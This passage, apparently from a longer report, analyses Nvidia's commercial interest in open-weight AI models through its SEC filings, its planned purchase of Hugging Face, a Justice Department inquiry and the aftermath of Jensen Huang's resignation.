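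| Share of the large model's work on Nvidia chips | Nvidia's units before | Nvidia's units after | Growth in calls needed to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55,000 | 6,360 | 8.6 times |
| 50% | 27,500 | 4,440 | 6.2 times |
| 10% | 5,500 | 2,900 | 1.9 times |
| 0% | 0 | 2,510 | None |

Judging by their announced capacity, OpenAI is close to the 50 percent row and Anthropic to the 10 percent row. LangChain's costs fell by 74 percent. If everyone's prices fell that much, the sixfold increase in calls needed in OpenAI's case would require a price elasticity of about 1.35, higher than any of the estimates from OpenRouter and cloud computing. The increase needed in Anthropic's case would require only about 0.5, which is within the range of those estimates. So routing work away from Anthropic could plausibly raise Nvidia's sales, while routing it away from OpenAI would probably lower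 them.

These figures are rough. Planning steps tend to be longer than routine ones, a small model may need several attempts, and switching models mid-task uses some extra computing because each model has to process the earlier conversation. All three would make the drop in computing smaller than 88 percent. But customers may also run agents all day that they would never have started at frontier prices, and Nvidia is clearly counting on this when it writes about "always-on agents".

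The chip shortage protects Nvidia for now. Some of the routine work may also move to PCs and desktop machines that Nvidia sells, where Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium don't compete.

The August releases are therefore mixed evidence about Nvidia's motives. A company that only wanted each customer to use as much computing as possible wouldn't have published Switchyard. But the releases fit a company that believes customers will run more agents if agents are cheaper, and wants those agents to run on its hardware. They also fit a simpler explanation, that other firms were going to offer routers anyway.

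### The warning in Nvidia's filings

Nvidia's most direct statement of what it could lose from restrictions on open models came more than a year before the letter, in a quarterly report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In that *Form 10-Q* (2025), filed on May 28, 2025, Nvidia wrote that "open-source foundation models" were rapidly becoming more popular with developers. It warned that any restriction on its ability to support other companies' applications and models, including applications built on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, could have a material impact on its business. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that this was Nvidia's first such warning.

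The warning is about rules that would limit what Nvidia itself may supply, such as the tuned software that helped users run Kimi K3. It doesn't directly mention laws that would stop American labs from publishing weights or American companies from using Chinese models. Either kind of law could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips, but Nvidia hadn't yet written in the 2025 version that open models create such demand.

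In its filing of August 26, 2026, Nvidia wrote that demand for open-source models and applications "promotes use of our products worldwide", and it included Kimi in its list of Chinese models. Nvidia had made both additions by May 2026, so neither Kimi K3 nor the letter can have prompted them. Nvidia also told investors in August that the government was considering limits on its support for models of Chinese origin, and that such limits "would favor our foreign competitors". This resembles Huang's argument that a developer abroad who can't run Qwen well on an Nvidia chip may buy a Huawei one.

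In its February 2026 annual report, Nvidia had already described the opposite risk, that developers would run open models on competitors' chips. So its lawyers saw open models as good for sales as long as developers usually ran them on Nvidia's chips.

Companies list many risks in these reports, partly to protect themselves against shareholder lawsuits, and Nvidia put this warning among pages of others about export rules. "Material" means that a reasonable investor would consider the information important, not that the loss would be large, and Nvidia gave no figure. Still, the filings show that Nvidia had identified a commercial interest in other companies' open models, including Chinese ones, almost fourteen months before Huang shared a letter that didn't mention China.

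### The agreement to buy Hugging Face

On September 3, 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, which had also signed the letter, for $12,930,300,000. The figure is evidently a joke, since 129303 is the hugging-face emoji's number in Unicode. According to National CIO Review's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 Billion*, about $11.9 billion is for Hugging Face's shareholders, and up to $1 billion is for shares meant to encourage employees to stay. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve.

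Hugging Face is the main public library for open-weight models. A lab uploads the weights with a page describing the model, its license and its test results. A developer finds the model by searching or browsing a list of popular releases, then copies a few lines of code to download and run it. According to Nvidia, more than 18 million people use the site, which holds over 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications. Hugging Face earns money by selling companies private storage and other business features, and by hosting models for customers.

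Nvidia would also get the team behind some of the most widely used AI software. Hugging Face's Transformers library turns a file of weights into a working model, and many developers use it as the reference when they adapt a new model to other software. Hugging Face also developed safetensors, a common weight file format that can't carry hidden programs, and tools for preparing text and training models. Inference engines such as vLLM download models from Hugging Face's site by default.

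Optimum, a set of extensions, may matter most to Nvidia's rivals. Hugging Face has developed versions of it for AMD's and Intel's chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. After the purchase, engineers who help customers run models on competing hardware would work for Nvidia.

The idea for the sale apparently came from Hugging Face. National CIO Review reported that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, approached Huang over the summer because the company needed more computing and support to grow, and that they reached an agreement within weeks. Huang also wrote that Delangue had come to him. Both accounts seem to come from people who wanted the deal to look friendly, but they make it less likely that Nvidia had long planned the purchase. Neither account includes the date of the first conversation, so it isn't clear whether the two companies were already talking when the letter appeared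 on July 24.

### Why Nvidia would pay so much

Hugging Face's annual revenue is about $150 million, and the company has said it is close to making a profit. Estrada (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia's $13 billion Hugging Face bet reveals Jensen Huang's vision* that the $13 billion price is about 86 times that revenue. The price is also much higher than the $4.5 billion valuation that investors, including Nvidia, Google and Amazon, gave the company in 2023. Even if all of the revenue were profit, Nvidia would earn only 1.2 percent a year on its money.

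The calculation changes if the purchase helps Nvidia sell chips. To earn 10 percent a year on $12.93 billion, Nvidia needs about $1.3 billion of extra operating income. At 70 cents of operating income per added dollar of sales, that requires $1.85 billion of extra sales, or 0.4 percent of the revenue it expects in fiscal 2027. A small shift in what developers buy would be enough, though the shortage would delay most of the benefit.

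The price is also small for Nvidia, equal to about 15 days of operating income at the rate it earned in the quarter to October. Morningstar's *Nvidia* called the deal financially immaterial but said it would strengthen the company's position among open-source developers. A company with this much cash can make such a purchase without estimating the benefit precisely, so the price is weaker evidence of Nvidia's expectations than it would be for a smaller buyer.

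A week before the announcement, Fortune (2026) suggested several commercial reasons. Open models give customers alternatives to the closed labs while keeping more of the market on Nvidia's hardware, and Hugging Face already runs its paid hosting on Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia might also use the site to fill unrented computing capacity that it has guaranteed. This last reason looks weak in the near term, because Nvidia's guarantees to cloud companies came to $36 billion in July, more than 200 times Hugging Face's total annual revenue.

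Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) described the purchase as a way for Nvidia to gain more control over the software and tools that AI developers use. Nvidia might also have bought the site defensively. If Google or AMD had owned it instead, new models might have arrived with better instructions for TPUs or AMD chips than for Nvidia's. That would have threatened Nvidia's position as the default, which it has spent two decades building with CUDA.

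Nvidia will have another reason to oppose laws against open weights once it owns Hugging Face, which it didn't yet own in July. A ban on publishing the most capable models would make the site less useful, and a rule against Chinese models could force it to remove some of its most popular ones. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* reports that Nvidia's filing listed changes in AI regulation among the risks to the deal and noted that some groups were lobbying for stricter rules.

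### What Huang promised, and what he left out

In his announcement, Huang promised that Hugging Face would remain open to the whole industry. His promises cover what developers may do on the site better than they cover what Nvidia may do with it:

| Activity on the site | Huang's promise | What he didn't address |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a model | Hugging Face will support open models "from every model builder" | What happens if the government restricts Chinese models |
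| Finding a model | Developers will choose the models they want | How Nvidia will order search results and lists of popular models |
| Running a model | Nobody has to use Nvidia's chips, and other chips and clouds will stay supported | Which chips and hosts the site suggests first, and how soon rivals' software gets updates |
| Using the site | None | Who at Nvidia may see downloads, searches and customers' private models |

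The order of search results matters because few people will compare 3 million models. Nvidia publishes more open models and datasets on the site than anyone else, with over 500 models and 250 datasets by its own count. It could rank Nemotron higher, or make a version in its own number format the recommended download, without breaking any of Huang's promises. Developers could still choose something else, but many accept what a site suggests.

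Usage data could be even more valuable. Hugging Face can see which models are becoming popular, which companies download them, and which chips its hosting customers rent. This information would help Nvidia's chip designers plan future products and help its salespeople find out which companies were downloading software for AMD chips. Some labs keep unreleased models in private storage on the site, and Huang didn't say whether the people who work on Nemotron would have access to that data.

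Huang also didn't say how long the promises would last or who would check that Nvidia kept them. Neutral treatment also costs money, and Hugging Face could keep supporting Trainium but assign two engineers to it instead of ten. Amazon would have trouble proving that Nvidia had broken a promise, since companies move engineers around for many reasons.

Nvidia has good reasons to be fair. Hugging Face is valuable because nearly everyone publishes there, and labs would leave if they thought Nvidia was hiding their models. Leaving is fairly easy, because anyone can copy openly licensed weights to another site. Nvidia itself published Lightning on both Hugging Face and ModelScope, a similar site from Alibaba. The Transformers library also has a permissive license, so other companies could develop their own version if they disliked what Nvidia did with it. But moving millions of links, scripts and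 habits would take much longer than copying weights. Open favoritism is therefore unlikely. Small advantages that nobody would leave over are a more realistic worry.

### The Justice Department's question

In late October, Reuters reported that the US Justice Department was asking whether Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would let it control a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not the specific questions. Nvidia replied that Hugging Face would continue to work with other cloud and chip companies.

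The concern with this deal is that Nvidia could favor its own chips on a site that its rivals depend on. Regulators normally ask whether the buyer would be able to do this and whether doing so would be profitable. The usual concern about mergers, that the combined company will raise prices, hardly applies because the two businesses barely compete.

Favoring Nvidia on Hugging Face could easily be profitable. If it drove away every paying Hugging Face customer, Nvidia would lose $150 million a year in revenue. About $214 million of extra chip sales, or one two-thousandth of Nvidia's expected revenue, would offset that loss. Hugging Face had no such incentive as an independent company. Its ability to favor Nvidia is harder to judge, because users can leave the site, but only slowly.

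*Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026) reported that the US Justice Department had already been conducting an antitrust investigation into Nvidia's broader practices for years. Nvidia wrote in its August filing that regulators in the European Union, the United Kingdom, China and South Korea had also asked for information about how it divides scarce chips among customers and about its investments in companies that build AI models.

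China approved Nvidia's earlier acquisition of the networking company Mellanox with conditions. In September 2025, Chinese regulators made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken those conditions by selling weaker chips in China to comply with American export rules. Huang's promise to support every model builder could similarly conflict with American rules if Washington sanctioned a lab like Moonshot.

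The Justice Department had not announced a decision by early December. It could approve the deal, sue to block it, or ask for binding conditions. Conditions on ranking and on the use of customers' data would fill the largest gaps in Huang's promises.

### Nvidia after Huang's resignation

Huang resigned on November 12, effective immediately, and chief financial officer Colette Kress became interim chief executive, according to PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). Board chair Harvey Jones said Huang had left after a disclosure about personal behavior that didn't fit Nvidia's code of conduct and standards, according to Kerravala (2026) in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* attributed his departure to an affair. Huang said he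 was willing to return, but Jones replied that the board didn't intend to reinstate him and wouldn't answer questions about its continuing investigation.

The change of leader is a partial test of why Nvidia supports open models. That support might weaken if it came mainly from Huang's convictions rather than from Nvidia's business interests, which would give the next chief executive the same reasons to continue.

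According to Kerravala, Kress told investors on November 17 that "our ambition will not change" and that business was going on as usual. She also raised Nvidia's growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70 to about 75 percent. Since supply limits Nvidia's sales, the new forecast probably reflects how many chips it can get more than any change in demand for open models.

Kress's published comment on the quarter's results was about Nvidia's people, its new Vera Rubin systems and its product plans. It didn't mention open models, whereas Huang's August comment had listed a "thriving open-model ecosystem" among the sources of demand. This could be an early sign of different priorities, but her statement was only a few sentences long, and she had to reassure investors five days after the founder left.

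Her earlier record suggests she knows the commercial case well. She had signed the August filing in which Nvidia said open models promote the use of its products, and told investors the same month that Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek run on Nvidia's hardware.

The clearest policy change since Huang left is a three-member panel on export controls, which Inquisitr reported Nvidia had created as he departed. Nvidia set it up in response to suspicions about where its chips end up, so it doesn't show whether the company will lobby for open weights as energetically as Huang did.

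By December 5, Huang had been gone for 23 days, too short a time for a change of strategy to show. Kress presented results for a quarter that had ended on October 25. Work on a new Nemotron model starts many months before its release, and the computing and Hugging Face agreements run into 2027 and beyond. An interim chief executive has little reason to cancel any of this. Kerravala noted that Nvidia had yet to show who would decide its direction.

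The Justice Department's review makes the test harder to interpret. Nvidia needs approval for the Hugging Face purchase, so it would have good reason to sound committed to openness in these months even if its new leaders cared little about it. A better test would be a decision that comes after the purchase closes and isn't already under way. For example, the permanent chief executive will have to decide whether to publish the full weights and training data of Nemotron 4 if it can compete with the models of Nvidia's largest customers.
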